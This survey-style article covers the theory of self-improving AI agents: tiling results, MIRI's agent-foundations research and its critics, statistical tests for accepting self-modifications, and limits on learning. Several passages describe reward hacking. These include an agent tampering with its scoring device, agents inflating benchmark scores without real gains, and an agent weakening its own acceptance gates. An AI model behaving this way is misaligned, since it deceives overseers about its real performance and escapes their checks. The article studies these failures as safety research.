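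Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to explain how they want an agent to treat new information. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. UDT 1.1 handles both cases correctly, because it uses evidence as an ordinary agent would unless it has a good reason not to. The researchers want the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking, but don't yet know how to get it.

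A second obstacle is the length of the sentences involved. To treat a day's thinking as an observation, the agent needs a probability for each set of beliefs it might end up with. But a sentence that lists all of a day's prices is much longer than any sentence the market assigns a price to that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, under which each change in prices counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. These rules are not enough, because they still allow the agent to be certain that its prices will never change. The 2025 paper ends with conjectures about what else to add.

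### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note that builds on the third theorem, weakens the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the error does not grow, and the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. In the example with actions A and B, ε is 0.5.

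In the note's next step, the agent faces the same decisions over many rounds. It tests strategies that each come with a predicted reward and follows those that deliver it. Under the note's assumptions, the agent's average error and its average preference for modifying itself both tend to zero. Every quantity in the final bound is one of the agent's own estimates, so the agent has access to the reasons for not modifying itself.

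An agent's average error can shrink toward zero even if it never stops making serious errors. If it made one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round, and the average would keep falling. That may be acceptable for small repeated choices, but a vanishing average gives little assurance about a single irreversible change, such as a rewrite that deletes a safety rule.

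The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's action at one decision carries no information about its action at another. The note gives two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for the best result within a restricted class of situations, which may not include the best result overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It never has to test a self-modification directly, because it can pretend to make the change and then act as the change would have required.

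In the earlier *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), a researcher who writes as Diffractor found that the argument for tiling failed if the agent sometimes explored, because the proof assumed the agent always took the action it rated highest. The working note avoids this problem by making exploration so rare that its effect on the average disappears. But the agent can try everything only if it survives every attempt and the rewards keep the same average over time. An agent that decides only once can't use this method.

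The results cover only self-modifications that fix a single response and leave the agent's system of beliefs unchanged. A more capable successor would probably form its own beliefs by its own methods. The note leaves that case open, because its proof needs one set of prices to value both the old agent and the new one.

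## The research programme that sought such a theory, and its critics

Much of the work on tiling, logical induction and trust in successors came from people who were at, or had recently left, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. In the 2010s MIRI devoted much of its work to a mathematical theory of agents, which it saw as the way to make advanced AI safe. It later gave up most of that research, although nobody had shown that such a theory was impossible.

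### From a verbal theory to a mathematical one

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organization in 2000. According to MIRI (2024), its original goal was to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization began working on how to make such an AI safe.

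Early on, Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence to have a compact theory. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". The paper, written almost entirely in prose, describes a mind as a system of specialized parts on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky attributed many of AI's failures to "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain everything about intelligence. He pointed out that someone can know a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing how to build one.

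Yudkowsky's aim later became mathematical. Edge's profile, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, describes his interest in a "reflective decision theory", a foundation for describing agents that rewrite all their own code but keep the same preferences. In January 2010 a reader asked him whether he wanted something like AIXI, which nobody can run but which might give designers ideas, or a blueprint for a real system. He said he wanted a blueprint, but would probably have to construct intractable theories first to understand what the blueprint was for. He thought researchers should begin with a precise but impractical design and work towards one that was both precise and practical. If they began with an imprecise system, they wouldn't know how to interpret their experiments. At the time, his research consisted largely of sitting over a notebook with Marcello Herreshoff for four to six hours every other day.

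MIRI made this kind of research its main focus in 2013, the year of the tiling paper. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives priority to "highly reliable agent designs", meaning designs for agents that would reliably pursue a set of objectives even in situations their programmers had never imagined. It treats this as the part of the safety problem with the most questions researchers could already work on.

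### The case for understanding a system before building it

*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, explains how MIRI chose its problems. MIRI asked what researchers would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. For example, suppose someone has a Jupiter-sized computer connected to robotic factories and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple and computing power is no obstacle, but nobody knows how to write the program.

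AIXI's method does not solve this problem. AIXI uses each possible explanation of its observations only to predict rewards, without examining what the explanation contains. That works for a task with a score, provided the agent can't tamper with the scoring device. If it can, the plan with the highest predicted score may well be to alter the device. An agent built to make diamond would instead have to identify the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count those bonded as diamond. It would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

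The essay compares MIRI's work to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfectly by searching every line of play. Practical programs took decades longer and never searched every line, but they relied on the concepts in Shannon's solution. MIRI hoped to supply similar concepts for agents.

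It also argued that testing alone would not be enough. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the circuits worked as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this.

The chess comparison makes a better argument about safety than about what engineers can build. Developers have since trained systems that write programs and plan long tasks, without anyone first working out how to solve the diamond problem with unlimited computing power. But the training methods do not let developers write down a goal and be sure the system will keep it as its understanding changes.

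Supporters of the research did not all expect the same thing from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four claims:

- Incidental utility: the research helps with some safety questions, whether or not other research would help more.
- Deconfusion: people must become less confused about agency before they can make advanced AI safe, even if they never produce a finished theory.
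- Precise specification: an exact theory would let engineers build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up.
- Prediction: an exact theory would predict roughly how any AI system will behave, including one whose internal workings nobody understands.

Predicting every system is much harder than designing one that people can understand. Showing that no theory could predict an arbitrary neural network therefore does not rule out building a different kind of AI, or the more modest goal of thinking more clearly. Rice and Manheim also warn that an imprecise theory may be useful for direct comparisons but too weak to build further theories on.

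### Whether intelligence has a compact theory

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, doubts that there is much for such a theory to describe. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and a system that is good at a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good modules. In his nine years in AI, he never saw the choice of overall architecture make a huge difference. He suggests that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have imagined it as a single object that a blacksmith could forge. Muehlhauser's list of Hanson's reasons includes a comparison of brains to cities and economies, where having many good parts matters more than the overall architecture.

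A participant in the online discussion *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* calls this the best single argument against MIRI's idea of intelligence. Another replies that the brain's modules grow out of a general learning system, as Cannell also argues. A third points out that a machine made of modules might still improve itself if one module could make new ones.

The success of language models counts against part of Hanson's view. Developers used the same general architecture and training method to produce skill in writing, programming and mathematics, without designing a module for each. But those skills depend on billions of learned weights, which nobody has reduced to a few principles. Hanson may have been right that a capable system contains a great deal of detail, but wrong about how much of it people would have to supply.

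In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the assumption behind MIRI's research. He thought intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, since human minds and neural networks are both so messy. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it, but fitness has no simple equation because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo later decided that the central disagreement was about how much people could learn about the AI systems they were worried about by studying an agent of unlimited intelligence.

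One critic of Ngo's argument replied that giving up realism about rationality would not much change his opinion of MIRI's research. That position makes sense if the research is meant to reduce confusion, which doesn't require an exact theory. Another reader compared realists to early astronomers who insisted that planets moved in circles. The astronomers were wrong, but closer to the truth than anyone who denied that the planets followed a simple rule. The comparison shows that a failed formula does not rule out a better one, though it gives no reason to expect intelligence to resemble planetary motion.

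Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he criticized. He thinks researchers should study intelligent agency much as they study physics, and he counts game theory and Turing's work on computation as parts of that science.

### A funder's assessment

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had to decide how much of this work to support. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its technical safety programme, agreed with MIRI that AIXI was an unsatisfactory account of how an AI should reason, and that not knowing what an advanced AI was doing would be a reason to worry. But he saw about a 20 percent chance that a mature theory of reliable agents would significantly help anyone build a safe AI, assuming that researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for other approaches.

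Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped engineers design a real AI system or fix its faults. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reports suggested that other work had more potential to reduce the risks. Dewey preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks, whereas a formal design would depend on researchers noticing every important problem in advance.

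Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. He also worried about small early choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. Soares did not expect most design mistakes to cause a catastrophe. He thought a careful team was more likely to find that its system did not work, or that it was visibly unsafe and the team couldn't fix it.

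Dewey still wanted some of the research to continue, because few others would do it if MIRI stopped. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of the assessment, includes a similar argument that a funder should support research based on a range of reasonable assumptions, and that no other group was exploring MIRI's combination of them.

Dewey expected the theory to be especially hard to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which supports his objection. Their success does not show that his preferred alternative is safe, because a system can learn to produce reasoning that people approve of without that reasoning controlling what it does.

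### What MIRI concluded and stopped

By 2017 MIRI had moved much of its effort to new, mostly unpublished projects that involved more engineering. Its researchers were looking for practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's judgement that this attempt had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

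This judgement did not cover the earlier research into ideal agents, which continued on a smaller scale. The same statement names two pieces of agent theory, infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as the year's most interesting public work. Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. MIRI was not immediately short of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million that year.

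MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. In January 2024 it had explained that it now put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level general AI would arrive in nine years.

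Not everyone accepted this reasoning. One MIRI employee argued in a note to the statement that research was still the organization's greater strength in the medium and long term. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If that is right, their slow progress suggests that a small group could not produce a usable theory in the time it thought it had, but it is only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

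MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. A reader of MIRI's newsletter asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause in AI development, would stop sponsoring the research the pause was supposed to allow time for. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the team had clearly been worth funding because it had produced good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

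### Agent theory in 2026

Without MIRI, some of these researchers had to look for support individually. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later published the 2025 work on trust. In other recent work, Wyeth and Hutter study AIXI's difficulties as an embedded agent, and researchers at Google DeepMind have used AIXI as a reference point for systems beyond the human level.

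The field is still small. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Iliad, the organizer, planned for about 35 people.

### A theory of trained systems

Most of this research studies agents that follow a decision rule written down by a mathematician. A trained network's behaviour instead develops during training, after developers have chosen the network, the tasks and the method for changing its weights. A different kind of theory would describe training and predict which sorts of behaviour it tends to produce. It would not have to cover every possible agent, or assume that the systems it covers are ideal or even consistent.

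One hypothesis of this kind concerns reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training may favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training, and each round strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. If every round uses the same task, a trick that works only on that task can be useful 1,000 times, as often as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer divides the rounds equally among 100 tasks, each trick can be useful only 10 times, but the general habit can still be useful 1,000 times.

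This matters because developers vary training to produce more general abilities, and the same variety could encourage a system to optimise for its grader instead of the intended task. Experiments could test the hypothesis by changing how varied the training is and measuring what the system learns. AIXI's optimality, by contrast, follows from its definition, so no experiment could overturn it. But a prediction about which traits tend to spread does not guarantee that a particular goal will survive when one system trains the next.

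### Outcomes without a framework

Even a reliable theory of training would not settle what a long chain of successor AIs might do to the world. Conitzer thinks researchers lack a clear way to reason about this. One person assigned to his working group on conditions for recursive self-improvement declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

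Conitzer suspects that the suggestions differed so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes. The process might stall. If it did not, it might produce a far stronger version of today's AI that still acted mainly through computers, in which case better computer security would be a sensible precaution. It might instead produce AI that ran factories and robots by itself but reasoned in terms people could follow. Or the AI might understand the world through concepts people could not grasp, so that asking people for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer does not know how anyone would show which outcome to expect.

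His evidence is one meeting and his own judgement, which do not rule out the existence of an adequate framework. But the theorems on tiling do not provide one, because they concern whether a successor will keep its parent's goal or standard of reasoning. A successor could keep both and still act in ways its makers had never considered.

Some people at AI companies hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes some help of this kind but thinks full automation is close to a contradiction in terms. People would still have to build the system that takes over the research, and they would have to get this last piece of alignment work right without a clear idea of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent.

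## Statistical tests in place of proofs

Engineers who can't prove that a change will improve a system can still test the change. Most self-improving agents try a change on some questions and keep it if the score goes up. Several researchers have proposed a standard that is stricter than this greedy rule but weaker than the proof a Gödel machine requires. Under this standard, the system accepts a change only if its test results would be very unlikely for a useless change, and the designer limits the chance of a mistake over the whole series of changes.

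*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a case where the greedy rule failed. An agent that writes programs proposed a new instruction for itself, to stop work once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 test problems, its average score rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent, so the rule accepted the change. On 300 other problems, the new version scored 67 percent and the old one 75 percent. The decision had rested on only six of the 40 problems, because the scores on the other 34 did not change.

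### A hundred useless changes

Suppose a system proposes 100 changes, none of which helps, and tests each at the 5 percent level, so that each has a 5 percent chance of passing. On average, five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent.

The greedy rule does worse. ZayxShawn (2026) tested it in *PACE* on small language models that rewrote their own instructions when no large improvement was available. The models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them brought no improvement. The most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

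A designer can keep the chance of any false acceptance during a whole run at or below 5 percent by dividing that 5 percent equally among the tests. With 100 tests, each gets a level of 0.05 percent. This works because the chance of at least one false acceptance is never greater than the sum of the chances for each test.

If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the kth test can have the level

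αₖ = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

The first three levels are 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms cancel when the levels are added, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. But later candidates face much stricter tests. The tenth has a level of about 0.045 percent and the fortieth about 0.003 percent, so the system will miss more real improvements as it goes on.

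### A test that works like a bet

PACE compares the old and new versions with a test that resembles gambling. Both versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, an imaginary gambler who started with $1 bets half their money that the new version got it right. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.

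If the new version is no better, the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, since a larger chance would bring the gambler's average fortune above $1. The system therefore accepts the change if the money reaches $20, which takes eight wins in a row, or more bets if some lose. For the tenth test in the schedule above, the gambler would need $2,200, or 19 wins in a row.

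Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value. The system can check it after every question and stop as soon as it is high enough. An ordinary test with a fixed number of questions loses its guarantee if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable.

PACE applies the 5 percent limit to each candidate separately, so it could still accept about five useless changes out of 100.

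### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, combine tests of this kind with a budget for the whole run. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Proposal: the system produces a candidate by any method and may screen it on development data.
2. Confirmation: the system freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test. It reserves the next part of the error budget, then collects fresh evidence. A failed attempt uses up its part of the budget too.
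3. Acceptance: the candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence reaches the required level. Later proposals start from whichever version is now in place.

Let U be a version's expected score on the chosen evaluation. An acceptance is false if the candidate's U is no higher than the current version's. If every useless candidate has at most its allotted chance of passing, and these chances add up to no more than δ, then

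P(the system ever makes a false acceptance) ≤ δ

With δ at 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every accepted change raises U. Candidate changes can depend on earlier results, as long as each confirmation is valid given everything that came before it.

This certificate covers less than the Gödel machine's proof, which compares the whole future with and without a rewrite. A Statistical Gödel Machine compares only the scores of two versions, so it could accept a change that raises the score but makes the system worse at finding further improvements. It also can't rewrite its own evaluator, confirmation data or budget record without a separate argument that the change is valid.

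In one experiment, the system adjusted a program that estimates areas under curves. Wu and colleagues compared four acceptance rules over 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each:

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
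| Screening, then a 5% budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The budget prevented the errors that screening let through, but so did testing each candidate at the 5 percent level, which required fewer tests. When the program had to be more accurate, even quick screening made no errors, so the extra tests had no benefit.

In artificial simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with false acceptances from between 3 and 4 percent to about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect and would have done no harm. It also made the system reject many useful changes. When most of the available improvements were small, the system accepted about 0.3 improvements per run under the budget, compared with 1.3 when each change was tested separately at the 5 percent level. A change that won 55 percent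 of comparisons had a 29 percent chance of passing a 5 percent test, but less than a 5 percent chance of passing under the budget if it was the tenth candidate to reach confirmation. With the same amount of data, a better test could have raised the tenth candidate's chance to at most 15 percent.

The paper's one demonstration on a real learning system used an image classifier. In 25,000 confirmation draws, the first candidate was right and the current version wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times. The system accepted the candidate, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The second candidate had looked slightly better in development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure can be run, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. The revised paper no longer counts several earlier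 learning results as certified, including a run of 40 proposals on image classification.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how long such improvement can continue. If the total error allowed over the whole run is fixed and divided among the tests in advance, and each attempt can gather only a bounded amount of evidence, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. The bound is far too large to predict when the system will stop improving, and it may not apply to a system that gathers more evidence for later changes. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable improvement can go.

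### Limiting the proportion of bad changes

Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, allows some mistakes in return for more improvements. It limits the "false evolution rate", the expected proportion of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a chosen margin. In the main experiments, the limit was 30 percent and the margin was 10 percentage points.

Because TRUST limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad, it can relax its tests as it accepts more changes. If it has already accepted four, one bad addition can make up at most a fifth of the total, so TRUST deducts only a fifth of the new test's level from the budget. For example, if a budget of 30 percent is spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first test has a level of 1 percent, and the gambler needs $100. After four acceptances, the level is 5 percent and the gambler needs only $20. A language model can move some of the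 budget towards candidates that look promising. Poor choices may waste the budget, but they can't raise the limit on the proportion of bad changes.

With a 10-point margin, the gambler bets that the new version is less than 10 points worse than the old one, so even a tie is weak evidence for the new version. A gambler who bets half their money gains about 6 percent from each tie. In trials with different margins, TRUST accepted no changes when the margin was zero. When the margin was 15 points, 58 percent of the changes it accepted brought no improvement.

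TRUST draws 40 questions in each round from the same pool of 200. The agent learns from its earlier results, so later candidates may do better on those questions than on new ones. To correct for this, TRUST requires stronger evidence when a question is likely to have come up before. With the setting used in the main experiments, the guarantee assumes that reuse adds at most about two percentage points to an unacceptable candidate's expected result. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right allowance for reuse from data.

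They tested TRUST on three benchmarks with two language models. On average, 46 percent of the changes the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.8 percent for TRUST. The final gains were much closer, at 23.6 points for the greedy rule, 22.4 for PACE and 24.8 for TRUST. TRUST's main advantage was stability, since its largest drop in score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 for the greedy rule. All the agents started with deliberate faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page, so much of the gain may have come from fixing obvious problems.

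Two tests based on Statistical Gödel Machines did badly. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. With 40 questions, the second test required the first candidate to lead by about 32 percentage points and the tenth by about 47. Both tests used fixed-sample formulas instead of bets, so the poor results reflect the choice of test and the small sample as well as the stricter budget.

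TRUST's guarantee, a limit on the false evolution rate, still allows a gradual decline. Ten accepted changes that each lowered the score by 5 points would lower it by 50 points in total, and none would count as an error. Researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this "bio-creep". It did not happen in the main experiments.

### The capacity of a self-modifying learner

A system that keeps adding to what it can represent may eventually fit any test data it sees, which would make its results on those data worthless as evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies the condition that prevents this.

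The condition concerns capacity, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points to which a set of rules can assign every possible pattern of yes and no labels. Suppose each rule labels numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Straight lines can label two points in any way, but they can't produce yes, no, yes on three because a line crosses zero at most once. Polynomials of degree d have a capacity of d + 1.

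Low capacity makes it harder to fit data by luck. For a set of rules with capacity K and a sample of m independent examples, the gap between a rule's observed and true error rates is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about

√((K + 3) / m)

up to a constant factor. If K is 10 and m is 10,000, this is about 4 percentage points. If K is also 10,000, it is about 100 points, which is no guarantee at all.

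Wang and colleagues prove that the set of all rules an agent could reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. "Learnable" means that some number of examples is enough to get as close as one likes to the best rule in the set, with any confidence short of certainty, wherever the examples come from.

The standard argument for the "only if" part starts with 2,000 points that the agent's reachable rules can label in every possible way. Suppose coin tosses determine the actual labels. After 1,000 examples, the agent knows nothing about the labels of at least 1,000 points. It will get half of those wrong on average, so its expected error rate over all the points is at least 25 percent, even though some reachable rule gets every point right. If capacity is unlimited, the same argument works for any number of examples.

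Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A version with one fixed rule has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can switch between infinitely many such versions may be able to fit any data. An agent can also lose learnability through steps that each look sensible, such as raising the degree of its polynomial whenever that improves the fit to its current data. Wang and colleagues prove that capacity can grow without limit if the agent's utility function rewards capacity, even if the agent proves that each change raises utility before making it.

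Gao and colleagues showed overfitting in practice by letting an agent propose and test changes on the same 20 questions for ten rounds. Its score on those questions rose by 24 points, but its score on other questions ended 2 points lower than it started. A memory that can grow without limit can store the answer to every test question, and one accepted change stored a question about a Lady Gaga album together with its answer. The agent then got that question right. But the word "album" also brought up the stored entry during a question about a South Korean band, which pushed a paragraph the agent needed out of view.

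Wang and colleagues propose two gates to prevent this. A change must keep the agent within a set of rules whose capacity has a fixed limit, and it must improve the validation score by a set margin beyond the possible sampling error. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least that margin. The agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of changes, because the error bound covers every rule in the set at once. But the required improvement can be large. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 validation examples, the sampling error is about 10 points, so a change must improve the score by about 20 points plus the margin, again ignoring the constant.

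Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often perform well on new data even when their capacity is too high for such bounds to be useful. Going beyond the limit therefore removes a worst-case guarantee, but learning may still succeed. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates, since doing so may increase its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside or adding a further gate for changes to them, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

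### Whether the evaluation measures the right thing

The guarantees require test data that represent the system's future work. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) points out that a self-improving agent may generate its own training data and influence its evaluator. Many standard theorems assume that the data and the evaluator don't depend on the agent, so they don't prove their conclusions for such an agent, though the conclusions may still hold. Sengupta adds a correction for this dependence to Wu and colleagues' test, but leaves it as an open conjecture whether the original guarantees still hold.

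Even perfect data can't correct a badly chosen score. Suppose a change lets an agent complete two more tasks per hundred, but also makes it delete a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. If the score is the proportion of tasks completed, the change will pass even a flawless test. Counting each deletion as a failed task would barely lower the average. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

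Agents also find ways to raise a score without doing the intended work. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, describes experiments in which 74 percent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips improved the measured score but not performance on the real task. On a benchmark of algorithm design, the figure was 47 percent. More test data would only make a system more confident in such changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that replacing proof with search does not remove this weakness if the agent's proposals can adapt to the evaluator.

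Selection can also change behaviour that nobody is measuring. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents chosen over many rounds for their grades on a set of tasks. On a different kind of task, the rate at which they exploited the score fell from 55 to 32 percent. This was an improvement, but a certificate for the grades would not have covered it and would have been just as valid if the rate had risen.

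## Theorems on what self-improvement cannot do

A system can use proofs and statistical tests to evaluate one change at a time. The theorems in this section concern how far any series of changes could go, however the system chooses them. Each theorem depends on assumptions about time, memory and outside information, though some researchers take these results as evidence that self-improvement must stall.

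### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

Solomonoff induction learns to predict any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a computable method could be nearly as general and still be simple.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always produces a guess at the next one. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one.

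No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any such predictor p, a programmer can write a program that runs p at each step and outputs the opposite of its guess. Suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 1 if there is a tie. It starts by guessing 1, so the first bit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the second bit is 1. That makes another tie, so the sequence continues as 010101… and p gets every bit wrong. A predictor that gives probabilities has the same problem, because the program can output whichever bit p gives the lower probability.

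The program that contradicts p is only slightly longer than p itself. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is little more than 500 bits. It follows that if p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then

K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, "always guess 0" learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever. The theorem rules out a simple predictor that learns all sequences up to a high complexity.

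A predictor of about n bits is also enough. Legg describes one that consists of some short code and h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough bits, then uses one that matches the data to predict what comes next. Writing down h takes about n bits. No program can calculate h from n, because a short predictor could then calculate h instead of storing it, which would contradict the theorem.

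### Predictors too powerful for proof

Legg also showed that mathematicians cannot identify the most powerful predictors by proof. For any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a threshold m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits.

If the system could prove one of these statements, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found the statement, then print the predictor in question. The program would need only the axioms, a search routine and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down if n is a million. But a predictor that powerful has a complexity of about a million bits or more, and a short program cannot print anything so complex, so the search must fail. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference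 machine.

Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same limits apply to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict those rewards. However, a Gödel machine needs to prove only that one rewrite is worth making under its axioms, not a result about every sequence of a given complexity. Legg's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

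### Whether a short learning rule could be enough

These theorems rule out a short program that learns everything up to a high level of complexity. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) similarly see no hope for an algorithm that people could implement and that could learn any computable data. The theorems do not rule out a compact definition of intelligence, since AIXI has one.

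One reply is that a short learning rule can gain complexity from data. The program that trains a language model is far shorter than the weights it produces, and most of the complexity in those weights comes from the training data. A theory could describe the learning rule without describing what the system learns from experience, much as Cannell suggested.

This reply is only partly right, because Legg's predictors already learn from unlimited amounts of the sequence they are predicting. That isn't enough for the hardest sequences, and other data would help only if they contained the right information, such as the number h. Ordinary text and pictures are unlikely to contain it.

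A better reason for optimism is that the hardest sequences to predict take enormously long to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far.

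That predictor is useless in practice because a single prediction after 100 bits would take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A useful theory would also have to limit the predictor's computing time and consider how quickly it learns. Legg regarded this as a much harder problem. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a theory could be compact.

Without outside data, a chain of programs can add very little complexity. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy cites a proof by Mahoney about a series of programs in which each one prints the next and receives no outside input. Anyone can recreate the nth program from the first program and the number n, so the nth can be only about log₂ n bits more complex than the first, plus a constant. For the millionth program, log₂ n is about 20.

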